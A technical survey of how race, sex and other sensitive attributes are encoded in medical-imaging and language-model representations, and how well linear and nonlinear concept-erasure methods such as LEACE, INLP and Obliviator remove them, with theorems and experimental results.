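Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found evidence that ordinary differences between patients, such as their diagnoses, help a network predict demographics from ultrasound videos of the heart. A network trained on 99,909 videos from Stanford predicted the sex of patients at Cedars-Sinai, a different medical centre, with an AUC of 0.85. For race, the AUC was only 0.63 to 0.71. A simple model given the Cedars-Sinai patients' diagnoses but no images distinguished white from non-white patients with an AUC of 0.62.

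Duffy and colleagues then changed the mix of patients. In one training set, for example, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the non-white patients were women, so a network could do well on race just by recognising sex. As they varied such imbalances in sex or age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the extreme it approached the AUC for recognising sex or age itself. Imbalances in race hardly affected the prediction of sex or age. (A network that recognises only sex can score this well on race only if the test patients have the same imbalance.)

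The experiment shows that one strong proxy can produce a high score for race, but not that this happened with the X-rays. In the heart videos, diagnoses alone came close to matching the network. In the chest X-rays, the networks scored far above 0.65, and Gichoya and colleagues had checked age and sex, among other characteristics.

That check omitted some proxies, however. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers identified race from only the histogram of an X-ray's grey levels, which keeps none of the image's structure. Other work found that the patient's position during the X-ray contributed a lot. *RadDiff* (2026) used software to describe in words how X-rays from white and Asian patients differed. It found marked differences in how often the images appeared normal, and attributes the prediction of race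 largely to non-biological confounders. This evidence is only suggestive, because a list of differences between two groups of images can't prove which differences a classifier uses.

A proxy such as an exposure setting affects every pixel, so it would also explain why one square of the image is enough to recover the attribute. Results from Gichoya and colleagues count partly against this explanation. Their networks also worked when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of machine. The networks transferred between hospitals too, which rules out a purely local practice as the explanation but not one common to many hospitals. On balance, the evidence favours a mixture of causes that includes proxies nobody has yet measured, and it doesn't rule out a physical component.

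Under either explanation, someone who wants to delete race from an image has no single part to cut out. But if the signal comes from how hospitals select and photograph their patients, balanced data and standard procedures could reduce it when the data is collected.

### Encoded and used

The networks above learned to predict race because researchers trained them on race labels. Their success proves that the images contain enough information to predict race, but it doesn't show what a network trained to detect disease without race labels does with that information. An attribute is *encoded* in such a network if someone can read it from the representations, and *used* if it affects the network's diagnoses.

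Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, show why the first does not imply the second. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays and then froze all of its weights except those in the last layer. They replaced that layer with a new one and trained it to predict race, which makes it a probe on the layer before. Then they did the same with three other networks:

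| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for race, by group |
|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Disease labels, white patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no medical images | 0.77–0.79 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on photographs cannot have learned anything about race in X-rays, yet a probe can predict race from it about as well as from the disease network. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in the pixels. An AUC of 0.78 therefore doesn't show that training on disease taught a network to recognise race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports the same similarity between diagnostic networks and one trained on photographs. It concludes that the diagnostic networks relied on race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

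A layer can contain information that the model's diagnosis doesn't use. For example, suppose a layer produces two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, with the same bell-curve distribution. The sign of x₁ + x₂ indicates disease, and the sign of x₁ − x₂ indicates the patient's group. A probe can read the group perfectly, and both the probe and the diagnosis need both numbers. But the sum and the difference are independent, so the diagnosis contains no information about the group. If disease and group were correlated among the patients, the directions that indicate them would overlap, and the diagnosis would contain some information about the group.

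Glocker and colleagues looked for such overlap in the disease network by examining the directions in which its representations varied most. They found almost no significant differences by race along the main direction that separated sick from healthy patients. Training a second network to predict sex and race as well as disease did not make it any better at detecting disease than the first network.

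Glocker and colleagues also compared the network's error rates between groups. Among patients with some abnormality, the network wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. That difference disappeared when the researchers balanced the test set for race, age and rates of disease. But the network still caught fewer cases of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in Black patients (72%) than in white patients (78%). The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warn that their methods could miss a weak connection. Errors in the original diagnoses could also produce such a gap. Gichoya and colleagues had made the stronger claim that medical models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments did not test it.

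Networks can learn to use a withheld attribute if it helps them predict the training labels. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) showed that networks can identify race and sex from brain scans in three datasets. Its researchers then trained classifiers to detect Alzheimer's disease on data they had deliberately imbalanced by race or sex, and found that the classifiers used those attributes as shortcuts. A hospital's data may not be that imbalanced. Testing whether a particular network depends on an attribute it encodes requires changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. One way is to erase the attribute, which researchers have tried on representations of chest X-rays.

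## What erasing a concept from one layer guarantees

Linear erasure removes a concept from a layer by removing directions. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation, and an input's position along it is the weighted sum of its activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept uses one such sum, so if an eraser makes that sum the same for every input, the probe can't tell the inputs apart. An engineer who tried to erase race from one layer of a diagnostic network by setting only the most informative activations to zero would repeat the auditor's mistake with the hundred proxies, because the remaining activations together would still reveal race.

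### From repeated projection to a formula

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) erase a concept with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear probe for the concept, flatten the direction it uses, and repeat with a new probe on the result until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class. They tested this on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the words most associated with men from those most associated with women. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

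INLP can remove more directions than it needs to, because the direction a probe relies on is not always the one that must be removed. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove this for linear regression, where removing a single direction, the covariance between the activations and the target, is enough. Their method, R-LACE, trains a predictor to recover the concept while choosing a few directions to remove so that the predictor does as badly as possible. For classification they found no exact solution and approximated one step by step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) got similar protection with a simpler method, a single projection based on the difference between the groups' means.

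*LEACE* gives an exact formula that also changes the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

Here x is the list of activations for one input and E[X] is the average list over all inputs. The matrix W "whitens" the activations by rescaling and mixing them until they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the whitened list that lies in directions correlated with the concept. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

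If the concept has two values and no activation is redundant, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − s(x) δ, with s(x) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − E[X]) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

where δ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The score s(x) is a single number for each input. Its average is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, because replacing x − E[X] with δ makes the fraction equal to 1. Subtracting s(x) times δ therefore removes exactly δ from the difference between the means, and the two groups end up with the same mean.

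### Why equal means are enough, and why they are needed

*LEACE* proves that a layer is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant, if and only if all groups have the same mean activations. To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor of sex and replace each woman's prediction with the women's average and each man's with the men's. This cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction is also the prediction for the group's mean activations. If the means are equal, everyone now has the same prediction, so the original predictor was no better than a constant.

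For the "only if" part, suppose the means differ by δ, and start from the best constant guess, which is the share p of women. Giving the activations small weights w changes the log loss (the usual loss for training classifiers) by −p(1 − p) w·δ, to a first approximation. Weights that point along δ therefore lower the loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

The theorem concerns loss, and a yes-or-no guess can still be accurate when the loss cannot improve. Suppose one activation is 0 for every man, −1 for 90% of women and +9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so the activation is linearly guarded. But the rule "woman if below −0.5" is right for all of the men and 90% of the women. A linear probe trained on log loss would not find this rule, because ignoring the activation minimizes its loss.

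### Erasing a hundred copies at once

The earlier example of a hundred independent proxies for sex shows LEACE's advantage over deleting columns. For these scores, the LEACE formula subtracts each person's average score from each of their hundred scores. Sex shifts all hundred by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes the shift. Only the errors remain, and they have the same distribution for women and men, so no probe of any kind can do better than chance.

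The auditor had to delete 96 columns to push accuracy below 70%. LEACE achieves 50% and gives up one dimension out of a hundred. If the hundred coordinates were exact copies of the concept, it would turn them all into the same constant. Redundancy therefore doesn't defeat linear erasure within a layer, provided that the copies are linear. (The complete success against nonlinear probes is special to this example, in which the groups differ only in their means.)

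LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP in real networks. Researchers have tried to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the layers of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. With 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

In another test in *LEACE*, researchers erased sex from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier then used to predict people's professions. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical difference between how often it correctly classified women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the difference rose to 0.158. Making the average representations of women and men equal across the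 whole dataset evidently left differences between them within professions.

### A concept that linear erasure leaves untouched

Suppose a layer has two independent activations, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The concept is "a and b are equal". When it is true, the layer contains (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), which average to (0, 0). When it is false, the layer contains (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), which also average to (0, 0). Because the means already match, δ and P are both zero and LEACE returns the activations unchanged. The product ab still identifies the concept, since it is +1 when the concept is true and −1 when it is false.

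This works the same way as the joint loan applications, where the form of address and the order of names revealed sex only when combined.

A stronger eraser would have to make the groups' entire distributions match. Some erasers aim at this, including the one in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which runs after a LEACE step. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and the eraser would have to remove it with no way to detect it.

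### How the concept can return in a later layer

A network's next layer can compute a nonlinear function such as |a + b|. If a and b are each 1 or −1, this is 2 when they are equal and 0 when they are not. The layer needs only two units, max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b), whose sum is |a + b|. If the concept is whether a and b are equal, a linear probe that could not detect it before this layer will detect it perfectly afterward.

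A later layer that receives only the erased activations cannot have more mutual information with the concept than they do. If information about the concept becomes linearly decodable again at that layer, it must have survived the erasure in nonlinear form.

This argument holds only if the eraser covers everything the later layers receive. A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each *token*, the word or word-piece at one position in the text, and its attention steps move information between positions. If the engineer erases a concept only at the last token, attention can copy it back from an earlier one. The group means also have to match at each position separately. Suppose an activation is higher for women at the first token and lower by the same amount at the second. The two groups then have the same average over both tokens, but a later attention step that gives more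 weight to the first token will recover the difference.

An experiment on a model for astronomy illustrates the problem. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used LEACE to erase how spread out a galaxy looks from the output of the first of 12 blocks of layers. Before the erasure, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this property, and afterwards it explained none. After the next attention step, a probe explained 91% again. The probe at the erased layer read the average over all positions, so the property may have survived in nonlinear form or as linear traces that cancelled in the average. (The erasure did do some damage, since the network's final representation became less informative about the galaxy's distance.)

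An engineer can instead erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. *LEACE* fits the erasers in order from the first layer because each erasure changes what later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unmodified network might not work when combined. The researchers scrubbed parts of speech from several language models to see how much the models depended on them. In the smallest LLaMA model, the average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. But even with scrubbing, a layer can still compute whether a and b match and use the answer before the next eraser removes its linear trace.

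### Predictions can reveal what a linear probe cannot

Suppose a company erases sex from the last layer of a network, so that no linear predictor can find it there, and then trains a linear classifier on that layer to predict professions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that, under an assumption, the classifier's predictions cannot reveal sex when there are only two professions. This guarantee can fail completely when there are more.

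With two professions, the classifier computes one weighted sum and checks whether it is above a threshold. Guessing sex from the predicted profession then means guessing "woman" whenever the sum is above the threshold, or the reverse, which is itself a linear rule for sex applied to the layer. If no such rule works, guessing sex from the predicted profession won't work either.

The assumption is that the layer is protected against threshold rules, which equal means alone do not ensure. The activation that was 0 for men and usually −1 for women had the same mean for both sexes, but a threshold separated them well. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for predictors with only two levels of confidence, one on each side of a threshold.

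With four classes, the two activations a and b are again enough for a counterexample. A classifier can give the classes the scores a + b, −a + b, −a − b and a − b, and predict the class with the highest score. Each score is linear, but choosing the highest is a nonlinear step, and it identifies which of the four combinations of a and b the layer contains. The first and third classes then mean "equal", and the second and fourth mean "unequal". Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions with a single value of the concept in each. A classifier with enough classes can then reveal the concept almost perfectly, however well the layer is linearly guarded.

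To test the theory, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions then revealed little about gender. The researchers also trained classifiers solely to assign labels that would reveal gender, and found that 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover nearly all of the gender information. These labels did not correspond to professions, so the experiment shows that a classifier can leak an erased concept but doesn't establish that ordinary classifiers will. It still undermines an argument in earlier work that a language model's last layer could not use an erased concept because the layer is linear, since that layer is followed by a choice between thousands of possible tokens.

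### When the concept is tied to the task

*Null It Out* noted that a whole dataset can be guarded for gender while gender remains predictable within a subgroup, such as the nurses. Erasure is difficult partly because a representation contains proxies, just as a table of data does. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that uses only two verb forms, "goes" and "walk". One coordinate of its representation encodes number (singular or plural), and the other encodes the verb. If an engineer erases the first coordinate, the second still reveals the number perfectly, because "goes" is singular and "walk" is plural. Removing all information about number would mean removing the verb as well. LEACE would do that here by moving both words to the same point.

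He and colleagues work out what this means for hospitals that share representations of X-rays instead of the images. The recipients may use the representations to detect a collapsed lung, but should not learn whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Because doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, recipients can infer a lot about the tube from the permitted diagnosis alone. They call this kind of inference *imputation*.

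Let β be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, minus the same share among patients without a tube. Now rank patients by diagnosis alone. In a random pair of one patient with a tube and one without, the diagnosis either ranks them correctly, ranks them the wrong way round, or ties. The first outcome is more common than the second by exactly β, and ties count as half, so

AUC from the diagnosis alone = 1/2 + |β|/2,

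where the absolute value covers the case in which the association is negative. He and colleagues call this the *imputation ceiling*. In their collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a collapsed lung, or 88%. Among the 17,814 images without a tube, 1,943 do, or 11%. So β is about 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

If a representation contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attacker can exceed the AUC ceiling of 0.886. A higher AUC would therefore prove that the representation contains other information about the tube, but a lower one wouldn't rule this out, because an attacker could use the diagnosis poorly and still detect tubes among patients who share one.

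### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

Global guardedness means that average activations are equal for patients with and without a tube. But the hospital needs them to be equal *within* each diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that a representation cannot satisfy both conditions if β is not zero and a linear score can still detect the disease.

Suppose such a score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube. Then it averages 0.88 over all patients with a tube and 0.11 over all patients without one. The difference is β, and global guardedness requires it to be zero. The score must therefore stop detecting the disease or start to depend on the tube within a diagnosis. One way to satisfy global guardedness is to lower every tube patient's score by 0.77:

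| Patients | Average score with no leak within a diagnosis | Average score after global erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 0 | −0.77 |

Both groups now average 0.11. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell who has a tube, and the score barely separates treated patients with a collapsed lung from patients with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

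A perfect nonlinear eraser would face the same conflict. If the representation is completely independent of the tube but still informative about the disease, it must reveal something about the tube to a person who knows the diagnosis. Even when β is zero, global erasure does not guarantee that the tube stays hidden from that person. Suppose the tube and the disease are unrelated and each is present half the time. A representation that contains only whether the two match (both present or both absent) is independent of the tube, but combining it with the diagnosis reveals the tube exactly.

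### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis and lets the overall means differ. For two diagnoses and two groups it removes at most two directions. The main results use RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and patients whose images the erasers had not seen:

| AUC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
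|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small nonlinear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would have passed two common audits. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new patients, the strongest attacker that wasn't given the diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.804, below the imputation ceiling. But an attacker that was given the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients who shared it, with an AUC of 0.771.

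The harm to the permitted task followed the pattern in the table of scores. For telling treated patients with a collapsed lung from patients with neither condition, the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For untreated collapsed lungs it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The theory predicts roughly this. If A is the AUC within each group and erasure changes only the offset between the groups, the AUC for the treated patients should be

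Φ((1 − β) Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve. With A at 0.89 and β at 0.77, that comes to 0.61. The prediction was less exact for the total loss from comparisons between the groups, at about 0.15 against a measured 0.13.

Some of the leakage comes from fitting the eraser to one set of patients and applying it to others. To separate this cause from the conflict that the theorem describes, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the same representations that the hospital would release. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still had an AUC of 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483, or about chance. So part of LEACE's leak comes from the conflict, though this part is small for linear attackers.

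The researchers looked for the same effects in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They chose 85 pairs of attributes, treated one attribute in each pair as the permitted task and the other as sensitive, and tested four networks. The values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.68. After LEACE, linear attackers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while nonlinear ones averaged 0.86 to 0.90. Attackers given the task label also averaged 0.86 to 0.90, and they kept 92% to 97% of the advantage over chance they had before LEACE.

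Most of the CelebA leak is therefore the usual failure to guard against nonlinear predictors, and it doesn't depend on a strong association. The conflict between the two kinds of guardedness appears in the linear results, which worsened as the association grew stronger. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of LEACE's accuracy loss in comparisons between groups. Over all 85 pairs, its benefit was too small to pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

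The evidence for a practical benefit comes mainly from one pair of concepts, tube and collapsed lung. Only about 34 images in each test set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE had few examples for estimating one of its two directions.

A poorly chosen erasure can also make the sensitive attribute easier to recover, as it did with the X-rays. An earlier method uses linear regression to estimate the attribute's contribution to each representation, then subtracts it. Most of the average difference between patients with and without a tube comes from differences in diagnosis, so the method moves patients with a tube away from others who share their diagnosis. This raised the AUC of a nonlinear attacker who knew the diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and by similar or larger amounts with two other networks. TC-LEACE lowered the AUC, but the same kind of attacker still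 reached 0.655 even when the researchers fitted it on the released representations themselves.

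## Training new probes on erased representations

Engineers who remove a concept from a representation usually track a score, such as a probe's accuracy, as they do it. Even when that score falls to chance, other classifiers may still be able to detect the concept. Engineers can check for this by freezing the representation and training a new classifier on it. Two early papers did this with popular removal methods and found that much of the information was still there.

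### An adversary at chance and an attacker above it

*Adversarial removal* removes an attribute from a network while the network is still learning its main task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used it on networks that process tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier used the list to predict the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same list. Each training step improved the adversary's predictions and also changed the encoder to make them worse.

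The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy for race fell to 49.0%, which looked like success. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same tweets, but it reached 56.0%. With tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. (The race labels were themselves guesses from each author's location and wording, so they track dialect more closely than race.)

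The same thing happened with the other attributes:

| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Share of the advantage over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |

For gender and age the adversarial training achieved very little, although the adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case.

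A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only to hide information from the adversary as it is at that moment. The encoder can change how it represents the information so that the current adversary can't detect it, and by the time the adversary has adapted, the encoder has changed again. An attacker trained afterwards has a fixed encoder to work on and as much training time as it needs. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had learned to remove the information only from the tweets it trained on. If so, attackers trained and tested on those tweets should have scored 50%, but they scored between 58% and 64%. The researchers also found that the tweets attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which the encoder may have had too few chances to neutralise.

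Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8% on the sentiment task, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none stopped the leak completely.

The 56% accuracy is for a single tweet, and somebody with several tweets by the same author could do better by combining the evidence. With 100 tweets, the bell-curve model used earlier for weak proxies gives an accuracy of 93% if the errors are independent and 68% if they have a correlation of 0.1.

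### Word vectors with the gender direction removed

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods for removing gender from word vectors. In vectors learned from ordinary text, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Researchers had measured this bias by a word's position along a *gender direction*, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One method, Hard-Debiased, sets that position to zero for every word except inherently gendered ones such as "mother". The other, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which the user can then drop.

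Gonen and Goldberg took the 2,500 most male-biased and 2,500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, excluding inherently gendered words. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the words to tell the two groups apart and tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 88.9% on the Hard-Debiased vectors, against 98.3% before debiasing. On the GN-GloVe vectors it was 96.5%, against 98.7% on ordinary vectors.

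The labels came from each word's position along the gender direction. Hard-Debiased had removed that position, but the classifier could infer it from what remained because debiasing had hardly changed the distances between most words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Even when an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without any gender labels, the clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with Hard-Debiased and 85.6% with GN-GloVe.

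These were the most strongly gendered words, so a classifier would do worse on typical vocabulary. The methods also removed a direction chosen in advance from a few words, which doesn't make the average vectors of male-biased and female-biased words equal. Later linear erasers corrected that, but a small nonlinear network could still recover gender, as the test of INLP on word vectors showed.

### Removing a property to see whether the network needs it

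*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes erasure as a test of whether a network uses a property that a probe can read. In one experiment, the researchers erased part of speech from BERT's representation of a word, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much erasing it changed the predictions, so BERT might make little use of a property that a probe can read with high accuracy.

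Where the erasure happens affects how to read such a result. If an engineer erases a property at an early layer and the output stays the same, the network may not have used the property, or later layers may have rebuilt it, as happened in the astronomy model. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edited a language model to make its text less toxic. They made the edit after the last layer because later attention steps partly undid edits at earlier layers by drawing on unedited positions in the text.

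Concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer, closes much of this route, although nonlinear traces may survive. Scrubbing part of speech made the smallest LLaMA model much worse at predicting text. Erasing random directions did not, so general damage from losing a few dimensions can't explain the decline. But words of different grammatical types also differ in meaning, and scrubbing would have removed some information about meaning too. The result shows that the model depended on part of speech or on something closely tied to it.

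### Three erasers designed to stop nonlinear probes

Three recent methods try, in different ways, to give the groups identical distributions and not just equal averages.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keeps a chosen number of directions and flattens the others. It looks for the directions along which the groups' distributions are most alike. To compare two groups, it uses a similarity k that is 1 for two identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are two random members of one group and y and y′ are two random members of the other, the distance between the groups is

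MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

This distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the earlier example, the concept was whether two activations, a and b, matched. LEACE left that layer unchanged, but LEOPARD's distance is above zero because the two groups occupy different corners of a square. Making either activation constant brings the distance to zero and hides the concept completely, but it also erases half the layer. The version of LEOPARD that works best on most benchmarks runs LEACE first, because the basic version handles strong linear signals poorly.

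*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a related measure called HSIC, which adds up the squared strengths of all the correlations between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. The paper's method, Obliviator, trains a small network to lower this dependence while keeping the new representation related to the old one. A second step rearranges the result so that the useful information is easier to find, and the two steps repeat. If labels for the main task are available, Obliviator can also use them to protect the information needed for that task.

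Simai and colleagues train two networks together. An encoder compresses the representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original representation from the code and the true value of the attribute. A penalty based on HSIC discourages the code from carrying the attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. In the case of a and b, the code could consist of a alone. This code would reveal nothing about whether a and b match, but a decoder given both a and whether they match could work out b.

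Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code retains all the other information in the representation. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of the attribute, which is false for gender and profession. It also assumes, rather than shows, that training made the code independent of the attribute, so the evidence for that still comes from probes and statistical tests.

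The three methods share a benchmark of short biographies represented by BERT, in which the attribute is gender and the main task is to predict one of 28 professions. Guessing "man" every time is right about 54% of the time:

| Eraser | Probe accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 56% | 66% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54% | 54% |
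| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, given profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Reconstruction plus independence | about 56% | about 74% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The Obliviator figures come from the comparison by Simai and colleagues, who reported the best of five training runs for each method. The LEOPARD figures come from a separate paper that used a smaller probe, so they may understate what remained.

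Nonlinear erasure has clearly improved. When Akbari and colleagues tested earlier nonlinear erasers with stronger probes, the probes still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance against the best of them, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had received extra training for the main task. With Obliviator, probe accuracy fell to about chance on all three datasets. Methods differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose on the main task. LEOPARD reduced probe accuracy on gender to 54% but lost 26 points of accuracy on professions, while the newest method reduced it to 56% and lost about 6 points. The newest method did less well on representations from a LLaMA model, where probes still identified gender about 63% of the time at a setting that preserved about 81% accuracy on professions.

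Race in tweets was harder for LEOPARD to erase. Even though it kept only 15 dimensions, it lowered a probe's accuracy from 88% to 57%, still above the chance level of 50%. The paper attributes the incomplete erasure to using a linear projection on a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sentiment accuracy fell from 76% to 70%.

### When a probe is too strong

A powerful probe might learn the property itself instead of finding it in the representation. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. If it predicts the random labels nearly as well as parts of speech, its success with parts of speech is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

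This objection is weaker when the question is whether an attribute has been removed. No probe, however powerful, can beat chance on people outside its training data unless the representation contains something related to the attribute. If a probe memorises which words are nouns and then recognises those words, an attacker can do the same, so the part of speech is still recoverable.

The people used to test a probe must not appear in its training data. The gender and age labels in the tweet experiments came from only 436 Twitter users, so a probe may have partly learned to recognise individual authors. The best of many probes will also score slightly above chance by luck. With 10,000 balanced test tweets, luck typically shifts accuracy by about half a percentage point, which could explain a result of 51% but not the 56.0% that Elazar and Goldberg found.

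### When a probe is too weak

Akbari and colleagues found that their probes were too weak when they tested a simplified version of Obliviator that did all its erasing in one step. Their neural-network probes scored no better than chance, as they would if the information were gone. But a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very intricate boundaries, was right about 80% of the time on the same representations. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks reached a similar accuracy. The erasure had left the information in a form that those networks had difficulty learning.

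An attacker who knows how the erasure works can recover more of the erased information. In their toxicity experiment, Simai and colleagues compared their method with MiMiC, an earlier method that shifts and stretches representations so that toxic and non-toxic text have matching averages and spreads. Before editing, a probe could identify toxic prompts 86.8% of the time, with chance at 50%. After MiMiC, new probes scored 71.3%, about what they could score from the prompt's topic alone. But anyone who knows MiMiC's formula can reverse it, and new probes trained after the reversal scored 84.9%.

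A probe can have chance-level accuracy even when it has found some of the erased information. In one of the tweet datasets, 63% of the tweets are in Standard American English and 37% in African-American English. Suppose a probe divides the tweets into two equal halves, and the African-American share is 25% in one half and 49% in the other. Both halves are still mostly Standard, so the probe's best guess is "Standard" for every tweet. Its accuracy is then 63%, the same as guessing without seeing the tweets, but its scores have an AUC of 0.63, where chance is 0.5. The AUC is therefore a more sensitive check when one group is larger than the other.

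### When removal destroys something else

Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma raised a different objection in their 2022 paper *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A probe trained to predict gender will use any feature that helps, including those that only correlate with gender. They prove that this is likely even when the features that encode the concept itself would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing whatever the probe relies on can therefore damage the main task and still leave some of the concept behind.

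Akbari and colleagues measured how this kind of damage depends on correlation, although Obliviator uses HSIC and not a probe to guide the erasure. They varied how closely race was tied to sentiment in a set of tweets and ran Obliviator until probes identified race only 55% of the time:

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
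| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

In each case, the sad tweets had the opposite proportions. The erasure lowered the score by less than one point when race and sentiment were not associated, and by almost 15 points when the association was strongest.

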